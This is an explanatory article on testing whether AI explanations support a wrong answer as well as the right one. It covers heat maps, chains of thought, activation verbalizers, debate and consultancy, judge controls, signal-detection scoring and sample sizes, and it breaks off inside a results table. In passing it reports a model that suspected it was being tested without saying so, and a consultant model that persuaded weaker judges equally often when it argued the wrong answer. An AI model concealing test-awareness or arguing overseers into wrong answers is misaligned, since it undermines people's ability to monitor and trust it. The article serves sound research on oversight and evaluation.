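# When an explanation would support the wrong answer just as well: how the failure arises and how to test for it

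## What it means for an explanation to support the wrong answer equally well

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning that tries to give people reasons for the outputs of systems too complicated to read directly. These explanations include heat maps laid over images, written descriptions of a network's internal state, and the step-by-step text that language models write before they answer. People use them to decide whether to accept an output, and developers use them to audit a system before release. An explanation is useful for these purposes only if it would have been different, or worse, for a different answer.

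*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows a photograph of a dog beside two heat maps for an image classifier. The heat maps look essentially the same, although one marks the evidence that the animal is a Siberian husky and the other marks the evidence that it is a transverse flute.

Both are attribution maps, also called saliency maps, which score each part of an input, such as each pixel, by how much it contributed to a given output. Rudin argues that such maps tend to highlight edges, and the edges in a photograph are the same whichever class the map is meant to explain. She objects in particular to papers that show only the map for the correct class. The maps for all the classes could be identical, even for a network that is always wrong, but a reader who sees only the dog highlighted beside the label "husky" will conclude that the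 network has recognized the dog.

Two matching maps give no reason to prefer "husky" to "flute", but they need not mean that the software is broken. A network might really use the same pixels for both classes. The dog's head could raise the score for "husky" and lower the score for "flute", and a map that records only the size of an effect would look the same for both. Such a map can still show which parts of the picture the network ignored, as Rudin grants.

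### The definition, and the tools it covers

An explanation tool is anything that takes an input and an answer and returns support for that answer, such as a picture, a paragraph or a whole conversation. A rival answer is an answer other than the one under scrutiny, which the same tool has to support for comparison. The tool fails when its support for the rival answer cannot be told apart from its support for the answer under scrutiny. Discrimination is the degree to which a reader or a measurement can tell the two apart.

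Attribution maps fit this definition directly, since the user chooses which class the map explains. Language models add several more tools, including the chain of thought, which is the step-by-step text a model writes before its final answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 1,000 recent papers on the technique and found that about a quarter explicitly treat it as a way to interpret the model. They argue that the text often diverges from the computation that led to the answer.

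An activation verbalizer is a model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. Its input is a vector of numbers, and its "answer" is a claim about what the vector represents. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a verbalizer alongside a second model that tries to rebuild the vector from the description, and rewarded accurate rebuilding. They used the method at the AI company Anthropic to audit the language model Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and it pointed to cases where the model suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. They checked their audit findings by independent methods, a sensible precaution because, by their own account, nothing in the training explicitly rewards a faithful description.

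In consultancy, one model argues for an answer and takes questions from a judge, the person or model that decides whether to accept it. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers before the judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) traces consultancy to work by Michael and colleagues in 2023 and debate to Irving and colleagues in 2018. Experimenters usually assign the consultant its side. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) let the consultant choose, and it convinced weaker model judges to the same degree whether it chose the correct or the incorrect answer.

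Whether an explanation supports the wrong answer equally well always depends on who or what is using it to tell the answers apart. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) studied how people read BagNet, an image classifier that builds one heat map per class, adds up the values in each map and outputs the class with the largest total. A few lines of code could therefore recover the classifier's answer from the maps without error. People who saw four of these maps for a bird photograph picked out the model's answer 50.4% of the time when the model had the species right and 30.0% when it had it wrong, compared with 25% for guessing.

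The result also depends on which wrong answer is used for the test. Failing to favor "husky" over "flute" is a serious problem for an explanation, but passing that test proves little because a flute is such an absurd alternative. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) shows how much the choice can matter. With one released verbalizer, the true account of a piece of internal activity beat accounts of activity from other conversations in all 320 comparisons, but it beat fluent alternatives that differed from it in a single false claim only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points and chance at 50%.

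### The likelihood ratio

The reason that equal support is no support is a matter of arithmetic. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, set it out for convincing outputs in general. Applied to an answer and its explanation, it reads:

posterior odds that the answer is right = prior odds × P(convincing | right) / P(convincing | wrong)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds of the claim unchanged.

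Suppose a model answers correctly four times in five, so that the prior odds are 4 to 1. Readers find its explanations convincing for 72% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. The ratio is 0.72/0.60 = 1.2, a convincing explanation moves the odds to 4.8 to 1, and the probability that the answer is right goes from 80% to about 83%. Now let readers find only 12% of the explanations for wrong answers convincing. The ratio becomes 6, the odds become 24 to 1, and the probability reaches 96%. The tool does equally well on right answers in both cases. All of the difference comes from the wrong answers, which a demonstration on correct examples leaves out. (The 60% is realistic: it is roughly the share of explanations for wrong predictions that participants convinced themselves of in the study by Kim and colleagues.)

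The weaker tool is also less informative when its explanation is unconvincing. If a tool gives convincing explanations for 72% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones, an unconvincing explanation lowers the probability that the answer is correct from 80% to about 74%. If the tool gives convincing explanations for only 12% of wrong answers, the probability falls to 56%.

Ten independent explanations from a weak tool, each with a ratio of 1.2, would multiply to a little over 6, as good as a single explanation from the strong tool. But as Kamitani and Shirakawa point out, independence is a strong assumption. Outputs from one model share its shortcuts and the quirks of its data, so their combined evidence levels off well before the last one is added. Sharpening a heat map or smoothing a paragraph does not help either, because by a standard theorem of information theory, processing data can lose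 the information they carry but cannot add to it.

With generative AI in particular, they worry about the denominator, the chance that a wrong answer looks convincing. Developers train language models to produce text that people find plausible, which does not guarantee that the text is true. A more fluent model's explanations can therefore be weaker evidence that its answers are right, if fluency raises acceptance of wrong answers more than it raises acceptance of right ones.

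This logic is not new. Kamitani and Shirakawa connect it to Francis Bacon's "table of absence", the practice of checking that a property is absent where it should be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and AI, made the same point in a blog post of 11 August 2007, quoted in the discussion thread *Seq Rerun Your Strength as a Rationalist*: "If you are equally good at explaining any outcome, you have zero knowledge." Knowledge is zero only when the ratio is exactly 1. Most real tools probably do somewhat better than that, so the practical question is how much better.

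### Given against not given, correct against incorrect

The husky example and the arithmetic make different comparisons. The husky example compares two maps that are supposed to explain different classes, which a tester can do without knowing what is in the photograph. The arithmetic compares correct answers with incorrect ones. A tester can easily confuse the two comparisons because on an ordinary example the model's answer is also the correct one, but the comparisons differ when the model makes a mistake. The table uses two photographs of huskies and a classifier that takes snow as the sign of a wolf.

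| | Correct answer | Incorrect answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **The model gave it** | "Husky", for the husky with no snow in the picture | "Wolf", for the husky in snow |
| **The model did not give it** | "Husky", for the husky in snow | "Wolf", for the husky with no snow in the picture |

*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that proposed the explanation method LIME, describes how its researchers deliberately built this classifier badly. They trained it on 20 images, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other images, it output "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture. LIME's explanation for a husky that the classifier had labeled a wolf highlights the snow.

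The model called the husky a wolf because of the snow, so a faithful explanation has to support "wolf" over "husky", even though "wolf" is wrong. An explanation tool can therefore perfectly tell apart the answers a model gave and those it didn't, while supporting every mistake the model makes. Passing that test doesn't show that the tool can distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

An explanation that faithfully reports a model's faulty reasoning can still expose the mistake if the reader knows something about the subject. "Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, describes a test in which 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course saw ten predictions, two of them wrong, from a classifier that labeled images as wolves or huskies. Ten students trusted the classifier before they saw the explanations and three did afterwards, while the number who named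 snow as a likely cue rose from 12 to 25. The sample is small, and since the same students answered the same questions twice with no comparison group, a second look may account for part of the change. The explanations showed that the classifier relied on snow, but the students had to know already that snow does not make an animal a wolf. When readers lack such knowledge, the same kind of explanation only gives them a reason to believe the wrong answer.

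Kim and colleagues measured both comparisons on the same maps. They used Grad-CAM, a common attribution method, on photographs of birds that most participants could not have named. Each participant saw four maps for four candidate species, with the names hidden, and said which species the model had output and which was correct. On photographs that the model got wrong, participants identified the model's answer 53.6% of the time and the correct answer 26.4% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. So the maps helped people identify the model's output but gave them almost no help in identifying the bird. On photographs that the model got right, the two scores were 69.2% and 71.2%, so testing only on those photographs would have shown little difference between the questions.

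Which comparison matters depends on what the explanation is for. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) counts a justification as good if it improves a user's ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. That standard is reasonable for text that helps someone decide whether to accept an answer, but it would be strange for a debugging tool, whose users already know that the output is wrong and want to find out why.

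### Plausibility and faithfulness

The distinction between the comparisons is similar to the older one between plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to its reader, whether or not it is true, and faithfulness is how accurately it describes what produced the model's output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that researchers often conflate the two, and that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for instance when a judge reads one beside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. Rudin gives an example from the same setting. A model might predict arrest from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in her data. A second model that uses race could reproduce most of those predictions, and the resulting explanation would be "because they are black", even though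 the first model did not use race.

Explanations can help people tell a model's correct answers from its incorrect ones without being faithful to how the model reached them. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a fictional tool that highlights random content words in a text when the model's output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is incorrect. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their accuracy would go up, even though the highlights are, by design, false claims about which words mattered to the model.

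Comparing the explanation for the answer the model gave with the explanation for an answer it did not give comes closer to testing faithfulness, but it is not conclusive. For example, a tool could draw a random pattern from the name of each class, one for "husky" and another for "flute". Its maps would be easy to tell apart but would have nothing to do with the network. A faithful explanation can also fail the test, because the same pixels may have mattered to both classes. Failure shows only that the explanation is no evidence for one answer over the other, but that is usually enough.

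A related problem is that a single answer can have rival explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that for many common questions about a network, several incompatible explanations fit equally well, so an analyst who finds one has little reason to think it is the right one. Comparing the support for rival answers will not detect this problem, because a tool might easily distinguish husky from flute and still give just one of five equally good explanations of why the model chose husky.

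Rudin's remedy, at least where the stakes are high, is to use models simple enough to read directly instead of explaining black boxes. Her evidence that such models lose little accuracy is stronger for structured data, such as criminal records, than for images. Jacovi and Goldberg object that a model's inherent interpretability is only a claim until someone verifies it. They cite attention, the weights a language model places on different words, which researchers had taken to be self-explanatory until later work cast doubt on it. They think a model that comes with its own explanation has to pass the same tests as any other.

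## Setting up a test: the rival answer, the controls and the score

To find out whether a tool would support a wrong answer equally well, a tester has to make it try. The procedure is much the same for a heat map, a paragraph or a whole conversation:

1. Fix the input, so that both explanations concern the same photograph, question or piece of internal activity.
2. Choose a rival answer by a rule written down in advance.
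3. Have the tool support both answers, under the same instructions and at the same length.
4. Hide which answer the model gave and which one is correct.
5. Have a judge choose between the explanations, or accept or reject each one. An automatic metric can take the judge's place.
6. Score the choices.
7. Repeat the exercise with controls, in which the explanation is missing, empty or taken from another item.

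The first step is to get explanations for a right and a wrong answer to the same question, so that the question's difficulty can't favor either explanation. If the right and wrong answers were instead collected from a model's ordinary work, judges might sort them well even if the explanations didn't help, because models mostly get easy questions right and judges can often answer easy questions themselves.

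Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, built a test of this kind for language models that check another model's work. Each of the 19 items was a request for a restaurant meeting several requirements. One restaurant met them all, and another failed exactly one, for example by costing too much. The researchers could pair the same request and customer reviews with a recommendation of either restaurant, and they used a template to generate a matching account of how the assistant had supposedly checked it.

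### Choosing the rival answer

An absurd rival answer such as "transverse flute" is too easy to be the only test, though a tool that fails it is useless. A rival very similar to the original answer is too hard, because good explanations for the two should overlap heavily. Siberian huskies and Alaskan malamutes, for example, both have a thick coat, pointed ears and a curled tail, which are real evidence for either breed.

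A sensible default for the rival is the runner-up, the answer to which the model gave its second-highest probability. It is a plausible alternative for the model, and the tester doesn't choose it. Kim and colleagues did something similar with bird photographs, where the four candidates were either the classifier's four highest-scoring classes or its top three and the correct one. If a test uses several types of rival, the results for each type should be reported separately, because an average over mostly easy rivals will make the tool look better than it is.

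Even with a good rival, the right amount of discrimination depends on the model's own margin. Suppose a classifier gives "husky" 52% and "malamute" 48%. The odds are about 1.08 to 1, and a faithful explanation should make the two answers look almost equally well supported. A tool that presents "husky" as the obvious winner has exaggerated the model's preference. At 95% to 5% the odds are 19 to 1, and near-equal support would be a failure. (A close split doesn't have to mean weak evidence. A photograph with a husky standing next to a malamute contains strong evidence for both.)

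The tester should therefore record the margin for every item and check that discrimination rises with the margin. If a language model's probabilities are not available, the tester can instead ask the same question many times and count the answers. However, a count of 52 out of 100 has a standard error of 5 points, so it can't distinguish a slight preference from none.

The margin is a benchmark only for comparing the answer a model gave with one it did not give. If the test is about correctness, one of the two answers to a 52-to-48 question is still wrong, and an explanation that points to something checkable could help a judge find out which. Dropping the close questions from that test would be a mistake, since users may need the most help with them.

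If a multiple-choice question has only two options and the model picks the wrong one, the rival answer is the correct one, so a judge's preference might reflect either the model's choice or the truth. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, used only questions with at least two wrong options. The experiments planted a hint that named one wrong option and used a second as the comparison. Similarly, when a model has answered wrongly, the tester can compare its answer with another wrong answer, so that any difference in support can't come from one of them being correct.

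### Making the explanations comparable

Explanations for the correct and incorrect answers have to be written to the same instructions and length, because judges react to both. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had one language model write the explanations for correct and incorrect answers to questions about images. For the plain explanations, they gave the model the image, the question and the answer, and told it to explain in 80 to 100 words why this was the answer. Heat maps have to share a color scale, because if the software stretches each map to its own maximum, a class with weak evidence can look as bright as a class with strong evidence.

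A language model reaches one answer by itself, but someone has to assign it the rival answer. Rationales written for an assigned answer differ from those a model writes while working out an answer, so a judge might be detecting only that difference. Assigning both answers removes this problem, but the test then examines justifications instead of the model's original reasoning.

A tester can also start from the original explanation and change its conclusion. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) includes a prompt for having a model rewrite its earlier explanation to support a different option, keeping the style and structure. The two texts then match closely, but only one has been rewritten, and signs of editing could reveal which one. A careful tester would therefore also have the model rewrite the original explanation in support of its original answer.

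The tester then has to hide any cues that would let judges succeed without the explanations. Heat maps should carry no class names, since anyone who can recognize a dog can pick the map labeled "dog" without looking at the colors. A written argument necessarily reveals the answer it supports, but the tester can conceal which answer the model gave. The tester should also vary the order of presentation. Eftekharizadeh notes that language models tend to favor options near the top of a list, and that bias would be scored as discrimination if the model's answer always came first.

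### What to ask the judge

Kim and colleagues asked participants to choose among four explanations. In another version, participants saw one prediction at a time with its explanation and said how confident they were that the prediction was right.

Showing one explanation at a time resembles ordinary use, where people get one answer with one explanation. But the acceptance rate then depends both on how well judges can tell right answers from wrong ones and on how readily they accept any answer. A judge who accepts every answer will accept every correct one. Showing explanations side by side removes that readiness from the score, because the judge has to pick one. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, make the general point that a forced choice involves no threshold for saying yes, so it measures only the ability to discriminate.

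For the same reason, a side-by-side test can't show that explanations make people too willing to accept answers. Judges also know that at least one of the explanations supports a wrong answer, a warning that users don't normally get. A tool could do well side by side and still mislead someone who sees only its explanation for the wrong answer. If there is money for only one format, showing explanations one at a time is probably the better choice, provided that judges see both correct and incorrect answers, because the tester can estimate the side-by-side score from the results.

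The wording of the question matters as much as the format. The question can be which answer the model gave, which answer is correct, or which answer the explanation supports. These are separate questions, and the third is easy to confuse with the other two. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* uses a prompt of the third kind, in which a model receives the rewritten explanation and must choose an option based on it. Any competent argument for a wrong answer will pass this test, so it is a useful check that the rewriting worked, but a high score does not show discrimination.

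Judges also need to be told how to treat a good answer with a bad reason. *Jev-ToM* (2026), an evaluation of how well models reason about what others think, uses separate instructions for the two possible tasks. In one, the judge picks the option whose answer and reason are both best supported by the story. In the other, the judge picks the best answer alone, and the instructions include a warning that an incorrect reason does not automatically make its answer incorrect. Without this warning, a judge might reject a correct answer because of a clumsy explanation, and the tester would not know whether to count that as an error.

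### Three controls

Suppose judges who see the explanations pick the correct answer 70% of the time. That is well above the 50% expected from guessing, but they might have reached 70% without the explanations. The simplest control is therefore to show only the input and the answers. Kim and colleagues compared their results with chance instead because the class names were hidden, so participants without heat maps would have had nothing to choose between. Tests of written explanations can usually include the control, because judges can see the answers.

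An empty explanation has the length and tone of a real one but no content specific to the item. The one that Cai and colleagues used begins with a claim to have examined the image carefully, then mentions important visual elements and spatial arrangements without naming any. *Jev-ToM* attaches the same neutral filler to every answer. This control separates the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of having any text at all. If judges accept more answers when filler accompanies them, some of the effect of real explanations comes from the mere presence of text.

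The third control is a real explanation taken from another item, which keeps the fluency, vocabulary and level of detail. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) used this control in *Quality Without Usefulness* with forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. Language models wrote explanations of the forecasts, and language models acting as judges estimated the size of each forecast's error. The researchers shuffled the explanations with a derangement, a reordering that leaves nothing in its original place, so every forecast got another forecast's explanation.

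| | Accuracy | Mean confidence (1 to 5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No explanation | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| The forecast's own explanation | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| Another forecast's explanation | 45.8% | 3.90 |

If the content of the explanations had helped much, the middle row should have stood out.

Borrowed explanations work as a control only if they are not obviously out of place. All the electricity forecasts concerned the same household, so an explanation from another week looked reasonable. One of the borrowed explanations that Cai and colleagues print discusses Tajikistan's share of the disease burden, while their sample question is about the GDP of several other countries. Judges rejected far more answers with such explanations than with filler, which mostly shows that they noticed the mismatch. A harder test would borrow an explanation from another item with the same answer, such as a different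 photograph of a husky. If the borrowed explanation does as well as the original, the original is about huskies in general and not about the particular photograph.

To test claims about how a model reached its answer, *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) suggests also comparing the model's reasons with those of a narrator that is given the choice and writes reasons for it afterwards. If the narrator's reasons are just as plausible and just as useful for prediction, then having those qualities shows only that the model can produce a believable account of a decision.

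When a metric replaces the judge, the control has to be produced by the same procedure as the thing being tested. Eftekharizadeh looked for signs that models were using the planted hint when they explained their answers. In one model, a direction in the internal activity (a particular weighted combination of its values) tracked the hint very accurately, and edits along it changed the model's output more than edits along a random direction with matching geometry. With only that comparison, the result would have looked positive, but a direction fitted by the same procedure to scrambled hint labels, which could carry no information about the hint, produced 61 to 76% of the same effect. Networks with random weights serve as a similar control when testing descriptions of internal activity.

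### Scoring with d′ and c

When judges accept or reject one answer at a time, the experimenter records two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of correct answers they accept, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of incorrect answers they accept. Signal detection theory converts these rates into one score for discrimination and another for readiness to accept.

The theory assumes that every answer seems right to a judge to some degree. Correct answers seem more right on average, but both types vary, and their values form two overlapping bell curves. The judge accepts whatever falls above a threshold. The first score, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the centers of the curves in standard deviations. The second, the criterion c, is the distance of the threshold from the point midway between them:

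d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means the judge can't tell correct answers from incorrect ones at all. A negative c means the judge is lenient.

Consider a judge who accepts 80% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones without explanations, and 90% and 67% with them.

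| | Without explanations | With explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| z(H) | 0.84 | 1.28 |
| z(F) | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| d′ | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| c | −0.42 | −0.86 |
| Accuracy, if half the answers are correct | 65% | 61.5% |
| Accuracy, if four in five are correct | 74% | 78.6% |

The explanations did not improve the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. They made the judge more lenient, so it accepted a third more of the wrong answers. With equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, accuracy falls by only 3.5 points, because the judge also accepts more correct answers, which offset most of the extra wrong ones. If four answers in five are correct, as they might be for a decent model, accuracy rises, and a tester who looked only at accuracy would report that the explanations helped.

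An acceptance can become weaker evidence that an answer is correct even when d′ is unchanged. Here its likelihood ratio, H/F, falls from 1.6 to about 1.3. Rejections become more informative, because a judge this lenient rejects few correct answers, but users mostly act on what the judge accepts.

The criterion can also move the other way. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, longer accounts of how the assistant had checked its recommendation made some of the model judges more suspicious, and the most susceptible one went from wrongly rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to 96%. (Their scores count a rejection as the "yes" response, so in their paper a negative c means readiness to reject. It is worth checking the sign before comparing studies.)

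Studies of people also need to account for participants who already had the same answer as the AI, since they have not been persuaded of anything. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) therefore counts hits and false alarms only among cases where the person's first recorded answer differed from the AI's.

If a judge accepts every correct answer, H is 1 and z(H) is infinite. The usual fix, the log-linear correction, adds 0.5 to the number of correct answers accepted and to the number of wrong answers accepted, and adds 1 to the total number of each. A judge who accepts 20 correct answers out of 20 then gets a hit rate of 20.5/21, or 97.6%. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, advocates of the correction recommend applying it to all the data, even when no rate is 0 or 1.

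The formulas also assume that the two curves are normal and equally wide. Researchers can check this with ratings, but not with accept-or-reject answers. Cai and colleagues had judges answer on a four-point scale from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct", which gives three possible thresholds and so three pairs of H and F. If the assumption holds, the pairs should fall on a line with a slope of 1 when plotted as z-scores. If they don't, d′ will change with the judge's leniency, and the area under the curve of H against F is a safer score.

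If the assumptions hold, a judge who compares two explanations side by side should choose correctly with probability Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the inverse of z. The judge in the example should pick the correct answer about 72% of the time, with or without explanations.

Scores from tests with different numbers of options also need to be adjusted before they are compared. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, subtract the chance rate from the score and divide by one minus the chance rate, so that 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. By this formula, 60% with two options and 40% with four both come to 0.20. This is a rough comparison, since signal detection theory gives a d′ of about 0.36 for the first score and about 0.5 for the second, because picking the best of four is harder than picking the better of two.

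### How many pairs

Small tests can't detect weak discrimination. Suppose the tester wants to tell a judge who picks the right explanation 60% of the time from one who guesses. The convention is to accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none, and to ask for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The number of pairs is

n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194

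The first term accounts for the variation expected from a guesser, and the second for the variation expected at 60%. The number of pairs needed grows quickly as the difference shrinks. Detecting 70% takes about 47 pairs, while detecting 55% takes about 780.

These have to be 194 different pairs. If ten people each judge the same 20 pairs, the tester has 200 judgments, but they aren't independent, because some pairs will be easier than others for everybody. With a correlation of just 0.1 between judgments of the same pair, the 200 carry about as much information as 105 independent ones. Adding more judges also can't show how the tool does on other material. Chen and colleagues had 4,551 judgments of only 19 items, and rightly treated the item as the unit in their main analysis. Lukassen and colleagues gave each of their 60 forecasts its own baseline difficulty in the statistical model, which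 serves the same purpose.

### When the test finds no difference

Suppose judges pick the right explanation in 107 of 194 pairs, or 55%. This is not significantly different from 50%, but it doesn't show that judges can't tell the explanations apart. The 90% confidence interval runs from 49% to 61%, so the true rate could still be 60%. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, describe treating a non-significant result as evidence of no difference as one of the most widespread misreadings in science. Such a result may mean that there is no difference worth caring about, or that the study was too small or too noisy to find one.

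A non-significant difference does not prove that a tool supports both answers equally well. This matters more here than in most fields, because equal support is the failure being tested for. A tester who treats non-significance as proof could fail any tool by running a small enough test.

An equivalence test assumes that there is a meaningful difference unless the data show otherwise. The tester first sets bounds within which a difference is too small to matter, such as 45% and 55%. Two one-sided tests then check whether the data rule out a true rate below 45% and a true rate above 55%. If the data rule out both at the 5% level, the explanations count as equivalent for practical purposes. The tester can reach the same decision by checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the bounds.

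| Correct choices | 90% interval | Different from 50%? | Equivalent within 45–55%? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 107 of 194 | 49–61% | Not shown | Not shown |
| 520 of 1,000 | 49–55% | Not shown | Yes |
| 5,200 of 10,000 | 51–53% | Yes | Yes |

In the last row the judges really can tell the explanations apart, but so rarely that it hardly matters.

The tester has to justify the bounds and set them before seeing the data. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, bases them on the smallest effect anyone would consider worthwhile. For explanations, the tester can use the likelihood ratio to choose them. A judge who is right 55% of the time provides a ratio of 55/45, or about 1.2, which barely changes the probability that an answer is right. Many users could reasonably ignore so small a change. If wrong answers are very harmful, the bounds should be narrower, and the test will have to be larger.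 Even if judges are purely guessing, the test needs about 860 pairs for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 5 percentage points, and about 215 pairs for 10 points.

Published results are often inconclusive. Denamganaï's 60.2%, for descriptions that differed in a single false claim, has a 90% interval of roughly 49% to 71%, which shows neither discrimination nor its absence. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that explanations raised their judges' confidence through the presence of text rather than its content, partly because real and borrowed explanations did not differ significantly. But the borrowed ones did not differ significantly from no explanation either, at the usual threshold (p = 0.051). On accuracy, their data are compatible with real explanations being useless or quite helpful. The 95% interval for the effect runs from cutting the odds of a correct judgment by about a third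 to more than doubling them, although they had defined a negligible effect as a change in the odds of no more than about 20%.

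## Testing attribution maps: does the map change when the class changes?

The most direct test of an attribution map is to keep the same photograph, compute the map for a different class and measure how much the map changes. The size of that change is the method's class sensitivity. Some popular methods have almost none because of how they calculate the map.

### Where the class enters the calculation

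An image classifier passes a photograph through a series of layers and ends with one score per class, the logit. A gradient map shows how much the logit for a chosen class would change if each pixel changed slightly. For the class "husky", the software does the following:

1. It runs the photograph through the network. After most layers the network replaces negative values with zero, an operation known as ReLU, and the software records which units this switched off.
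2. At the output, it writes a 1 for "husky" and a 0 for every other class.
3. It works back toward the photograph. At each layer it blocks the units that were off and multiplies by the layer's weights.
4. At each pixel, it usually adds up the absolute values for the three color channels.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, write steps 2 and 3 as a product of matrices:

gradient = (W₁ᵀM₁)(W₂ᵀM₂) ⋯ (WₙᵀMₙ) v

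Each W holds a layer's weights, each M records which units were on, and v is the list of zeros with a single 1. Only v depends on the class, so changing "husky" to "flute" moves the 1 and leaves every matrix the same. The two maps can differ only if some effect of that change remains at the pixels after multiplying by all the matrices. Step 4 then discards the sign, which can hide even those remaining differences.

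Grad-CAM traces gradients back only to the network's last convolutional layer, not to the pixels. That layer outputs a stack of small grids, or channels, each of which shows where in the picture some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the class's logit with respect to every cell, averages the gradients over each grid to get one weight per channel, and takes the weighted sum of the grids. It then sets negative totals to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the photograph.

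Here only the weights depend on the class, and the grids stay the same. Suppose one channel has the value 10 wherever there is thick fur and another has the value 3 at the eyes. The weights for these channels are 0.9 and 0.5 for "husky", and 0.9 and 0.1 for "malamute". The husky map is then 9 on the fur and 1.5 at the eyes, and the malamute map is 9 on the fur and 0.3 at the eyes. The eyes count five times as much for "husky" as for "malamute", but both maps are brightest on the fur.

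### Why some methods lose the class

Gradient maps look noisy, so researchers have changed the backward pass to get cleaner pictures. Several methods, including some versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), start with the class's score and divide it among the units of each earlier layer. They count only positive contributions, so each step backward multiplies by a matrix with no negative entries.

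Sixt and colleagues proved that a long product of such matrices tends toward rank one, where all columns are multiples of a single column. The theorem assumes that the matrices converge to a limit with no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. For example, suppose every layer multiplies by the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and each column of the product is a two-pixel map for one class.

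| Layers | Map for class A | Map for class B | Angle between them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | 18.4° |
| 2 | (5, 3) | (3, 2) | 2.7° |
| 3 | (13, 8) | (8, 5) | 0.4° |

After three layers, both maps have about 62% of their total on one pixel and 38% on the other. The class still changes the overall brightness, but software normally rescales a map before displaying it, which removes that difference too.

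The maps converge because each new column is a weighted sum of the old ones with positive weights, and such sums are closer in direction than the columns they combine. Negative entries sometimes prevent this. For example, if each layer's matrix has rows (1, −1) and (1, 1), the two columns stay at right angles however many layers there are.

Real networks have a limited number of layers, so the theorem alone doesn't show how far the collapse goes. Sixt and colleagues measured it on the image classifier VGG-16. With one positive-only version of LRP, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph differed by less than 0.0004 on a scale from 0 to 1. On 200 images, they also compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random one, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical pictures. The affected methods scored very close to 1, and the others scored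 between 0.4 and 0.8. One modified method, DeepLIFT, didn't collapse because it lets positive and negative contributions mix. When the researchers removed the mixing, it collapsed too.

Guided backpropagation, which is popular for its sharp outlines, also gives nearly the same map for every class, but the rank-one theorem does not explain why. The method keeps the negative weights and instead sets negative values to zero at each step of the backward pass, which makes the calculation nonlinear. Sixt and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work by Nie and colleagues, which concluded that the method tends to reconstruct the input image. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) similarly argues that such maps show the input information used in a decision rather than scores for the inputs.

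People took a while to notice that some attribution maps hardly change when the class changes, partly because most benchmark photographs contain a single object, and a map that outlines that object looks right for the correct class.

### A test with the top two classes

Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, turned the comparison into a statistical test for Grad-CAM and related methods. For each photograph, they made one map for the class the network ranked first and one for the class it ranked second. They kept the brightest 5% of pixels in each map and calculated the share the two maps had in common. Identical maps would share 100% of these pixels, and two random selections would share about 5%.

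They took 1,000 validation images for each network and kept those it classified correctly. They tested the null hypothesis that the median overlap is at least 50% using a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test. This test subtracts 50% from each overlap, ranks the differences by size, and checks whether the negative differences have the larger total rank. A p-value below 0.05 counts as evidence that the method draws different maps for the two classes.

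The table gives the p-values for five existing methods and for CASE, the researchers' own method. They tested each method on four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The last column shows the DenseNet results with maps from a different layer.

| Method | ConvNeXt | ResNet | VGG | DenseNet, last convolution | DenseNet, final normalization |
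| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-CAM | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 | <0.0001 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.018 | 1.00 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | 1.00 |
| AblationCAM | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | <0.0001 | 1.00 |
| LayerCAM | <0.0001 | 1.00 | 1.00 | <0.0001 | 1.00 |
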